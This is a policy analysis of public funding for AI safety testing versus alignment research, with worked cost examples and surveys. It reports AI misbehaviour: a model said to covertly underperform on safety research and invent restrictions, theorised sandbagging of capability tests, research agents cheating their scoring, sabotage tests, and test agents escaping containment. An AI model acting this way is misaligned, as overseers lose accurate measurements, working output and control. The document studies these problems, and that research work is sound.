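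Satellites increased *a* from the worked example, the chance that companies would use a fix they already had. AI tests can do the same for jailbreak defences, filters and access rules, because developers know how to improve these. But nobody has a reliable fix for a model that hides its aims, so public pressure can only lead to more research or a delay.

A delay may still be worth paying for. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes gives two likely reasons why a developer might release a catastrophic model: it wrongly thinks the model is safe, or it thinks a rival will do something just as dangerous anyway. A test addresses the first reason directly. It can help with the second if developers agree in advance which results require which mitigations, because each then has less reason to fear that caution will let a competitor take the lead. Such an agreement needs exact thresholds,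 which the governments that met in Seoul in 2024 left for later.

Tests can also guide research. When Redwood Research's simulated monitor missed many of the planted vulnerabilities, other researchers gained a specific problem to solve and a way to tell when they had solved it. The worked example leaves out this benefit because it covers only one model, and research on today's failures might produce a fix for a later one. The value of this benefit depends on whether somebody funds the research.

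### How far can a government trust a pass?

The test in the example was perfect. Suppose instead that it misses 30% of dangerous models, though it still never flags a safe one. A government with stopping power will now release the models that the test misses, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.3 × 90 = 5.4. The value of the test falls from 8 to 2.6. It reaches zero at a miss rate of 8 ÷ 18, or about 44%. Above that rate, the government would do better to ignore the test and hold every model. If it doesn't know the miss rate and trusts the test anyway, it can end up worse off than with no test, by 2.8 at a miss rate of 60%.

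A test needs to be much more accurate when it checks a repaired model than when it checks a new one. A repaired model still has a 50% chance of being dangerous, compared with 20% for a new one, so a larger share of the models that pass will be dangerous. If the second test has a miss rate of *m*, then repairing and retesting a dangerous model is worth 3 − 45*m*, which reaches zero when *m* is about 7%. If the test misses 30% of dangerous models, the government should hold every model it catches rather than repair it.

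In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim responds to this kind of worry by arguing that even bad evaluations give some information, and that without them people rely on "vibes". This is a good reason for a government to run imperfect tests, but only if it knows roughly how bad they are.

Current methods may be unable to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that tests establish only the minimum a model can do. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with better instructions, extra tools or more training. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited a common type of memory error in only 5% of cases. When another team gave the same model better tools, it succeeded in 71% of cases at the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several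 attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about tests for misuse, at least in principle. For these tests, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous behaviour out of a model, and they can have advantages such as access to versions without safety training. But these advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model or somebody steals it, and a hostile state may have more skill and money than the evaluators.

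They are much less hopeful about models that act on aims of their own. Evaluators might fail to draw out abilities that such a model could use by itself. The model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* compares problems of this kind to the Volkswagen scandal. In 2015 American regulators found that the company's cars switched to a cleaner mode in laboratory tests but emitted nitrogen oxides at about 40 times the legal limit on the road.

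There has been at least one report of a leading model holding back. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, shared a thread in which Marcus Williams wrote that GPT-6 Astra "covertly underperforms on safety research tasks". Williams said it often made surprisingly little progress on certain kinds of safety research, and invented obstacles or restrictions without telling the user. This doesn't show that Astra recognises tests, and the cause could simply be excessive caution. But measuring its research ability on those tasks would give too low a score.

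Evaluators sometimes try to catch a misaligned model by giving it an apparent chance to do harm unobserved. Apollo did something similar with a simulated trading firm. Bad behaviour in such a test shows a real problem, but good behaviour shows much less because the model may have guessed that it was being tested.

Tests can also exaggerate a danger. AISI has criticised research on "scheming", in which models secretly pursue their own aims, and compared it to early attempts to teach apes language. Mayne writes in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that AISI wanted proper control conditions, clearer definitions, less reliance on anecdotes and fewer inflated claims.

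In the worked example, the government loses 2.4 in benefits if a test wrongly flags 30% of safe models. If the test also misses 30% of dangerous models, its total value is 0.2, so it is barely worth running. Companies still rely on such tests to reassure the public. Stein-Perlman found that developers' published reports on dangerous capabilities mostly did not support the safety claims the developers based on them.

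He also notes that one can show a system is safe either by showing that it lacks dangerous capabilities or by showing that it is safe even with them. The first stops being possible as models improve. OpenAI already rates Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, so a government would learn very little from another test showing that it can hack. It would learn more from testing whether the safeguards hold, and if it kept paying for capability tests out of habit, it would be wasting money as the critics describe.

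Barnett and Thiergart think testing contributes to basic science, helps society prepare for AI's effects and gives policymakers shared evidence to argue about. They object to using it as the main way of ensuring safety. They also attribute its limits to measuring only what a model visibly does, which suggests that research into models' internal workings could help. In the example, lowering the miss rate from 30% to 20% would be worth 1.8, three times as much as the fix adds to a perfect test. Some of the best spending on testing may therefore be on research into better tests.

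### Why alarming tests attract attention

Even a well-funded testing programme may measure the wrong things. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, Leicht argues that incentives favour dramatic tests of capability. When testers find that a model can do something frightening, they get attention and journalists get a story. The developer benefits too, because a model that could run a cyberattack sounds like a powerful product.

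People are less easily interested in how likely a model is to misbehave than in whether it can misbehave at all. Leicht says a headline about a model that schemes in 1% of cases is almost as good as one about a model that schemes in 50%. For the government in the worked example, that difference could determine whether the model is released.

People also interpret capability results in opposite ways. Those who already worry about AI see proof that the model can do harm, while sceptics answer that it did so because the testers told it to. Leicht thinks this makes it hard to agree on a threshold for stopping a release.

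His most serious point is that if developers keep releasing models after alarming test results and nothing terrible follows, officials learn to ignore the next alarm. Sceptics can then say that the testers were worried about o1 as well. In the example, each ignored warning lowers *q*, so a test can reduce the value of later ones.

Leicht suggests ending each evaluation with a clear recommendation, anywhere from "don't release" to "release without limits", and stating whether the concern is about that model or the general trend. The recommendation could come from a neutral body instead of the testers. AISI would find it difficult to make recommendations because it has always avoided responsibility for release decisions. But a minister who has read a recommendation can't easily claim the results were unclear.

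Testers can resist the incentives Leicht describes. AISI's supply-chain test of Astra measured how often the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, which is much closer to what he wants. Sceptics couldn't say that the testers had told the model to attack, though they could fairly point out that the filters were off.

### Test sets wear out

METR's best-known measurement shows how quickly a good test can become outdated. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a human. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 managed tasks of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026. But the plausible range for Claude ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR needs some tasks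 that a model fails in order to estimate its limit accurately, and Claude had solved some of the hardest in the set.

By November 2026 METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, but this didn't solve the problem permanently. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say, in the full title of their update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

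How long a test set lasts depends on how fast models improve. If the hardest tasks in a new set are eight times as long as any the best model can complete, the length of task that models can handle has to double three times before they can solve the whole set. That takes 21 months if the length doubles every seven months, as METR found for the period since 2019, or a year if it doubles every four months, as more recent estimates suggest. AISI's expert-level cyber tasks lasted about as long, going from impossible for models to mostly solved within a year.

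A government should therefore treat test sets as a large, recurring expense. *Building technology to drive AI governance* says that METR often spends person-months on a single set of tests, because people have to attempt the tasks themselves and then read through what the models did. Deeper investigations take even longer. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

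AI may eventually reduce these costs by writing the tests, but METR's update suggests it can't yet. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Some test sets stop being useful before models have mastered them. Pesce (2026), in *Why Evals are Hard*, blames developers who optimise for the test and contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. Scores then rise faster than ability. On a safety test, this could make a dangerous model look safe. State testers have some protection because they can keep their questions secret, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

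Newer tests may also measure the wrong thing. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks were unrealistic because a computer could score them automatically, they involved no other agents, and mistakes rarely had serious consequences. He also thinks the people who attempted them were a small and biased sample.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on such tests with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. METR's new open-ended tasks address part of this criticism. Until such tasks are common, officials should be careful about treating a rising score as a forecast of when a danger will arrive.

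### When a test gets out

In the summer of 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and AISI reached real systems because the facilities didn't contain them well enough. Such accidents can cancel much of the value of a test. If each test in the worked example had a 2% chance of causing a loss of 90, its value would fall by 1.8 on average, from 8 to 6.2 for a perfect test and from 2.6 to 0.8 for one that misses 30% of dangerous models. Further value is lost when testers have to stop work, as AISI did with its riskiest cyber evaluations.

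These accidents are a stronger argument against underfunded testing than against testing itself. Evaluation infrastructure, such as sealed networks, live monitoring and staff to watch the agents, is easy to cut because it produces no results to publish. The accident at OpenAI happened in the company's own evaluation, so a smaller state budget wouldn't have prevented it. A secure public facility that companies could also use might have helped. A government that needs to save money on testing should run fewer dangerous exercises and keep paying for proper containment.

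## Does public money for alignment research reduce risk?

There seems to be no public evidence yet that a publicly funded alignment project has made a deployed AI model safer, but it is early. The Alignment Project, the £27 million fund that AISI leads, made its first awards only in February 2026. The case for moving money from testing to alignment research depends on the research working, somebody trying it on a model like the ones people use, and a developer then adopting it. Outside researchers can fail at each of these steps, often because they lack enough computing power and access to the best models.

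### What the grants have produced

The AI Security Institute's fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, or about one in 13 of those submitted.

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI, which tracks where information on the web comes from and how far to trust it. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive or pursue a hidden aim. No results from this grant seem to have appeared yet. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, though AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

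An economics grant has already led to a paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026). It uses mechanism design, the study of which rules and rewards lead people to act well when they know things the rule-maker doesn't. In its examples, a user wants the AI's action *a* to match the situation *θ*, and loses (*a* − *θ*)² when it doesn't. The AI behaves as if its own loss were (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. The user doesn't know the AI's bias or how capable it is. A capable AI can sandbag (deliberately do badly) in a test, but a weak one can't pretend to be capable.

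The user tests the AI and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable models are less biased, the user does as well as if she had known everything from the start, because a capable model gains freedom by showing what it can do. If more capable models are more biased, a good score would only bring tighter limits, so a capable model would do badly on purpose, and the user can do no better than give every model the same permissions. This should worry governments that rely on capability tests. But the paper describes itself as preliminary and its examples as deliberately stylised, and developers would need a good deal of experimental work before they could use the theory.

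The Stanford project on a more predictable optimiser draws on physics. A related paper, *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), did not result from the grant. It appeared in January, the month before the awards, and its acknowledgements list other funders.

The most useful result so far is negative. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026), funded by the Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, examined a prominent alignment method. Developers usually train a language model on huge amounts of text and then on examples of how it should behave, but the examples can't cover every situation. Alignment midtraining adds a stage in between, in which the model trains on many documents that describe the rules or motives it should have. Developers hope the model will then apply them in situations the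 examples miss.

The researchers invented a world in which a model decides which ship to send on a trading run, and can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter of seven rules. They trained the model on 190 million tokens (fragments of words) of documents about the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest choice was also the one the charter required. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the second stage of training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

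Midtraining also did little to make up for missing examples. In another experiment, every example followed the charter, but the examples covered only five of the seven rules. For the two rules that appeared only in the documents, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. A developer that relied on midtraining to cover such gaps would be taking a serious risk, at least if its method resembles the one in the study.

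Canada's public programme is at a similar stage. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, announced in February that CIFAR's research programme for Canada's AI safety institute would fund two of its projects on making advanced AI more trustworthy and secure. The projects are part of the same international funding round as the British awards. It is too early to judge either country's grants, because a three-year project that began in spring 2026 would be less than a quarter of the way through by November.

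Britain's Systemic AI Safety Grants are older, but they fund work on society's resilience, so even excellent results would not show whether alignment research works. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* puts each grant at up to £200,000, so the 20 grants total at most £4 million.

### From a grant to a safer model

Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of the Alignment Project's 60 projects produces a method that works in the laboratory, that a third of those 12 methods also work on the most advanced models, and that developers adopt half of the ones that do. The fund would then have given developers two new methods at £13.5 million each, which could be good value if either one prevented a disaster. But if half of the 12 methods were never tested on an advanced model, developers would adopt only one.

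Grants help most with getting a first result. They pay for salaries, and the Alignment Project also provides computing credits and advice from AISI's researchers. Some theorists need little more than this support.

Testing a method at a realistic scale is much harder for outsiders. Baines and colleagues trained open models with up to 110 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is large for a study outside the big companies. But to save money, they used only a tenth of the data from a full open-source recipe for teaching a model to follow instructions, and they skipped some of the later stages. They warn that their methods may not match current practice at the leading companies, which don't publish enough detail to check. A company could therefore dismiss the result, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was right to do so.

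Computing credits only partly solve this problem. A researcher who pays to use a commercial model can send it questions, but usually can't retrain it from an early stage or examine its internal computations. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. Even AISI doesn't always get full access. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for signs that they would sabotage safety research. The team could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

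A developer could run the test itself, but this would use chips that it wants for other things. In Gan's theoretical model (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026), extra computing for safety research has to come either from customers, who then get less service, or from research on stronger models, which then takes longer. Testing an outsider's method would take computing from the same uses. A grant to a university doesn't change this, so the developer has no more reason to run the test than before.

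If the method passes, the developer still has to adopt it. The developer may reject even a method that doesn't slow the model down, because its own staff have built something similar or because the method doesn't fit its training process. Outsiders who have never seen that process will struggle to design for it. The funder may not find out whether the developer adopted the method. UK AISI requires recipients of its Challenge Fund to report against performance metrics, but a project could meet all of them without changing how anyone trains a model.

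OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all support the Alignment Project, so AISI could, at fairly low cost, ask them to try the project's best methods on their own models and publish the results. The announcements of their support don't mention a commitment to do this.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 could make the first step much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models, including deception, seeking power, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

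For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and got a score. It could then see the other agents' results and try again. The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance. It was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if there was any benchmark it didn't improve. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers, and a separate evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

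The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the automated methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human ideas. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

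The comparison between humans and agents wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A second try might have changed that. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading companies might have done better.

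An agent still cost far less than a human, about $4 an hour compared with $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one person's work. These figures leave out the chips and the work of building the benchmarks.

Other caveats matter more for whether the methods would make a deployed model safer. Agents of this kind need a benchmark to improve on, and some failures are too new or too rare to have one. The check on general abilities was loose enough that the methods passed even though instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviours, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance, but none of the winning methods came from cheating.

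Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The midtraining study gives some reason to worry that they might not. In one of its experiments, after reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks, a model that had trained on the charter was only 8 percentage points more likely to follow it than a model that hadn't.

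Anthropic also tried the approach on a leading model. It had Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version.

If agents can search for training methods this cheaply, the case for public grants could become stronger or weaker. An average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 would pay for far more experiments than before. Anthropic has released the software, and most universities can afford half an hour on one chip. But developers can run the same search at the same price on better models. Only Anthropic could have done the Opus 4.8 experiment, because outsiders don't have early versions of its models.

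Developers will therefore probably fix many measurable failures themselves, so a public grant for that work would add little. Public money should achieve more where the agents get stuck, by funding research on failures that nobody can yet measure or paying people to build the missing benchmarks.

### What would companies fund anyway?

Companies had good reasons to pay for some alignment research even before they could automate it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by kind of research. They then asked whether each kind would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

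| Research area | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Interpretability | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 4% |
| Honesty | 4% |
| Safety by design | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 3% |
| Model organisms | 1% |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0% |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0% |

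Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to stay neglected without outside money: model organisms, safety by design, and interactions between AI systems. Companies had published little on them and had weak incentives to do more.

This count is out of date, and it leaves out work that companies kept secret. At least one gap has narrowed since. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes control in Google DeepMind's safety work, whereas the 2024 count found no company papers on it. But the review lists teams and research agendas rather than counting papers by category, so it can't show how the shares have changed.

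Some of the Alignment Project's choices look good by the 2024 categories. Scientist AI is safety by design, and much of the economists' paper is about how several AI agents could keep one another in check. The Stanford optimiser is a weaker case, because any developer would want faster, more predictable training, and other funders were already supporting related work. Its grant may still be worthwhile if it pays for larger tests than those funders would have. Companies have strong reason to develop midtraining themselves but much less reason to publish a study showing that it is brittle, so the grant for that study probably added something.

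Public grants could also replace charitable ones. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's main backer, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million, spread over three years, is about the same amount per year. If charities responded by moving their money elsewhere, the field would gain much less than £27 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also funds outside work. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, including Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect scheming.

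The shortage of researchers limits what any of these funders can achieve. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising ideas than people to work on them. A grant that brings an economist or a physicist into alignment research therefore probably adds more than one that pays someone who would have done the same work at a company. Even this is uncertain, since Andrew Koh, one of the three economists, also lists Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

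AISI could measure additionality better by asking what became of the 41 shortlisted projects it turned down. If most found money elsewhere, the grants probably added little, but if most never started, the case for a second round is strong. OpenAI says its contribution allowed the round to fund more projects that had already been vetted, without influencing the selection. At the average grant, its £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects.

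### Research that also makes models more capable

Alignment research can also speed up development of the systems that create the risk. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful. The Stanford team will test whether a change to a model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance. Anthropic's automated researchers would probably work on capabilities too, if somebody replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of coding or mathematics.

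Companies often adopt a safety method because it makes their models more useful. A company will readily use a method that makes its model follow instructions more reliably, because customers want that. It needs some other motive, such as regulation or fear of a scandal, to use a method that only makes the model safer. Grants of £27 million are also unlikely to speed up capability research noticeably, because developers already spend far more on it.

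This is a reasonable defence of alignment research, but a weaker defence of paying for it with public money. Companies will adopt methods that improve their products, and they would fund those methods themselves. A government adds more by funding safety work with little commercial value, but then it can't count on commercial pressure to get the results used. It would need an agreement with developers or a legal requirement.

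In Gan's model, a regulator who commits early to a fixed share of computing for safety research loses little by not knowing how well the research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities. Gan adds that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. A grant-maker has the same difficulty, but could at least ask applicants how their method might speed up capability research and whether they would publish it if it did.

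### Showing that a method works

A weak test can make a failed method look like a success. When the researchers in the midtraining study asked their models about the charter, the model that followed it 90% of the time knew and endorsed it about as well as the one that followed it 13% of the time. An evaluator who only talked to the models would have passed both. The difference appeared only when the researchers gave them choices in which following the charter cost money.

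Anthropic's automated researchers depended just as much on good tests. When they tried to raise a model's score on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests. They needed several benchmarks for each behaviour, and Chen and colleagues needed a hidden benchmark and simulated conversations to check the results. All of this is evaluation work that had to be done before the automated researchers could start.

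Tests for the most worrying failures are still weak. Souly and colleagues placed models in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They warn that their tests could miss a model that attempts sabotage only when it is highly confident it won't be caught. Until such tests improve, nobody can show that a training method has removed this behaviour.

If a government funded only research, the grantees or the developers would have to test the results. Grantees want their methods to succeed and lack access to the most advanced models. Developers have access, but they also have products to sell and may withhold bad results. AISI has better access than the grantees and nothing to sell, though it chose the projects and would presumably like them to succeed. It could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning the trials to evaluators who did not help choose the projects.

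These trials would need separate funding. In the illustration above, 12 of the 60 projects produced a method worth trying on an advanced model. If each trial cost a hypothetical £500,000, the total would be £6 million, or more than a fifth of what the Alignment Project has awarded.

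## What splits have been proposed, and what would justify one?

Nobody appears to have defended an exact ratio between testing and alignment research. Existing proposals instead set a total budget for AI safety as a whole, for a testing body, or for an alignment programme. A minister can still decide whether to spend the next pound on testing or alignment research, mainly by asking who would act on a test result and who else would fund the work.

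### A third for safety

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known figure in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They also estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. By that rough measure, a third would be at least a tenfold increase.

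This proposal divides funding between safety and capabilities but doesn't specify how to divide it within safety. A government with 90 units to spend on AI research would have to spend 30 on safety. It could meet that target by putting 27 into testing and 3 into alignment research, or the reverse.

Bengio and his co-authors list what the money should pay for, but not how to divide it. One group of topics needs breakthroughs and includes honesty, robustness and interpretability. They argue that without progress on these, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who take that risk. The other group includes tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of alignment, and defences against AI-enabled attacks. When a test might miss a danger, a government has to leave a wide safety margin, so better tests let it work with a smaller one. These are good reasons to fund both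 groups, but they don't show when a government has spent enough on either.

Companies seem to be far below a third. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. This is a rare fixed share for alignment, but it applies to only one company's computing and leaves out testing. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 commits them to monitoring and outside audits but, according to Gan, sets no amount of computing for safety research.

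### Budgets for testing bodies

The most detailed budget for a testing body comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It listed the jobs the government's AI Action Plan gives to CAISI, worked out the staff and computing each one needs, and arrived at $84 million a year. A minimal version would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the President requested for CAISI for fiscal 2027.

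In the $84 million version, $24.6 million goes to developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring the field, which together make up 46% of the total. Most of the rest pays for computing, contractors, support staff and sharing the results. The budget has no line for alignment research. The closest is $3.5 million for bringing expertise into government, which includes working with researchers on interpretability and control. Even if all of it counted as alignment research, it would be 4% of the budget.

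Estimating the cost of each job is a sensible way to set a budget, but it covers only jobs that somebody has already assigned. The Action Plan assigns research on interpretability and control mainly to DARPA, so this method gives CAISI almost no money for it. That result reflects how the plan divides the work and does not show that CAISI should do no alignment research.

The estimate also depends on how long tests stay useful. The think tank expects most evaluations to run for many years before they need major updates, which would let their developers move on to other work. If CAISI's tests become outdated as quickly as AISI's expert-level cyber tasks did, CAISI will have to keep rebuilding them, and $84 million will buy less testing than the plan assumes.

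*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, comes closest to proposing a split. It calls for an enlarged CAISI with $67–155 million a year and a further $155–275 million to set it up. Security operations, mostly attacking models and assessing how people could misuse them, would get 25–35% of the staff. "Technical research" would get 40–60%, but it includes evaluations as well as alignment and interpretability, so it counts as mixed.

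The top of that range doesn't fit the memo's other figures. Security, policy and support staff together take up at least 50%, which leaves at most 50% for technical research. The alignment share could therefore be anything from almost nothing to half. The memo does suggest an order, in which the government could build the core evaluation work first and add full emergency response later.

Other proposals also combine testing and research. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Policy Recommendations* asked Congress for $47.7 million for NIST's AI research, standards and testing in fiscal 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* would put the science of AI, standards and work on security risks into one new laboratory. In Britain, techUK welcomed the extra £120 million for AISI without saying how to divide it.

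### Manhattan Projects

Supporters of large alignment programmes tend to offer a historical comparison instead of a budget. An opinion article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal calls for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to pursue many neglected approaches to alignment at once. If nobody knows which approach will work, trying many of them improves the chance that one does. This is a reason to fund a variety of approaches, but it doesn't show how many are enough.

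The comparison with the Manhattan Project doesn't settle the order of magnitude of spending. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* puts the original project's cost at $24 billion in today's money. Lawfare reports that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4% of American GDP a year, which would now be $100 billion a year.

Alignment researchers could not soon spend sums this large. The Alignment Project received about 800 applications, and its average grant was £450,000. Funding every applicant at that average would have cost about £360 million, roughly 2% of $24 billion. A government that wanted to spend much more would have to train researchers first or pay for very large computing projects.

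The Foundation for American Innovation favours spending on computing. It wants the government to pay for training runs with no obvious commercial value, because these would show what models can do years before such models are economical to build. Under the counting rule, finding out what a model can do counts as testing. A "Manhattan Project for AI safety" could therefore be mostly a testing programme that builds dangerous models to study them.

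Private funders have sometimes supported testing and alignment research separately. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) describes several Open Philanthropy funding rounds, including one that gave $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks and another that planned $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Testing's share of those two sums is 38%, but nobody chose that split. Open Philanthropy also ran a later call for better evaluations, and the $40 million covered some testing, such as finding out whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. An advantage of separate calls is that people who build tests don't compete with people who develop training methods, and outsiders can see roughly how much each group gets.

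### What 53 researchers would fund

O'Brien and colleagues also asked researchers what deserves more money. They invited 515 people, most of whom had published on the survey's topics, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics. Only one of those who gave their background worked mainly for a government.

The survey covered 105 topics. Respondents chose the fields they knew and marked, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements about each topic:

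- Importance: solving the topic's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each topic's two average scores to get its "promise", with a maximum of 25. They then ranked the 76 topics that had at least three ratings on both scales, some of which are shown in the table. In debate, AI models criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report information it has learned, even when its ordinary answers don't reflect it.

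| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14–15 |
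| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 8 |
| 51 | Defences against jailbreaks | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |
| 69 | Training with AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |

Evaluation ranked high, with six of the top ten topics about improving tests for dangerous capabilities. The top topic was predicting which new abilities appear as models grow. The usual alignment methods ranked much lower. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders with less than $10 million to spend over two years start with independent tests, tools for overseeing AI systems and test environments for groups of AI agents.

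The exact order means very little, because so few people rated each topic. If one of the three people who rated weapons tests had scored the topic's importance two points lower, it would have dropped from 2nd place to 14th. Many respondents may also have favoured their own field, since they were told to rate topics they knew.

One of the better-supported results favours mitigation. Monitoring of AI agents came fourth, ahead of cyber evaluations, and the nine people who rated it largely agreed. Under the counting rule, monitoring belongs with alignment research because a monitor is a safeguard, which changes the system around a model.

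Alignment topics ranked lower mostly because they scored lower on tractability. Respondents rated eliciting latent knowledge slightly more important than better evaluation methods (4.25 versus 4.14), but much harder to advance with $10 million in two years. A private donor with that sum should probably follow the ranking. But a government can spend more, for longer, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest it is well placed to fund important topics that need large, long-term investment. They found eight such topics, some in computer security and others in how models work internally.

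The definition of importance also assumes that somebody puts the solution into practice, which favours work whose results people tend to ignore. A weapons test scores highly if a government acts on its findings, but the respondents didn't have to consider whether one would, or whether a company would adopt a new training method.

The answers are also becoming outdated. Cyber evaluations ranked fifth when a better test could still give an early warning. That is much less true now that leading models complete most of AISI's expert-level tasks.

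### A model of computing power

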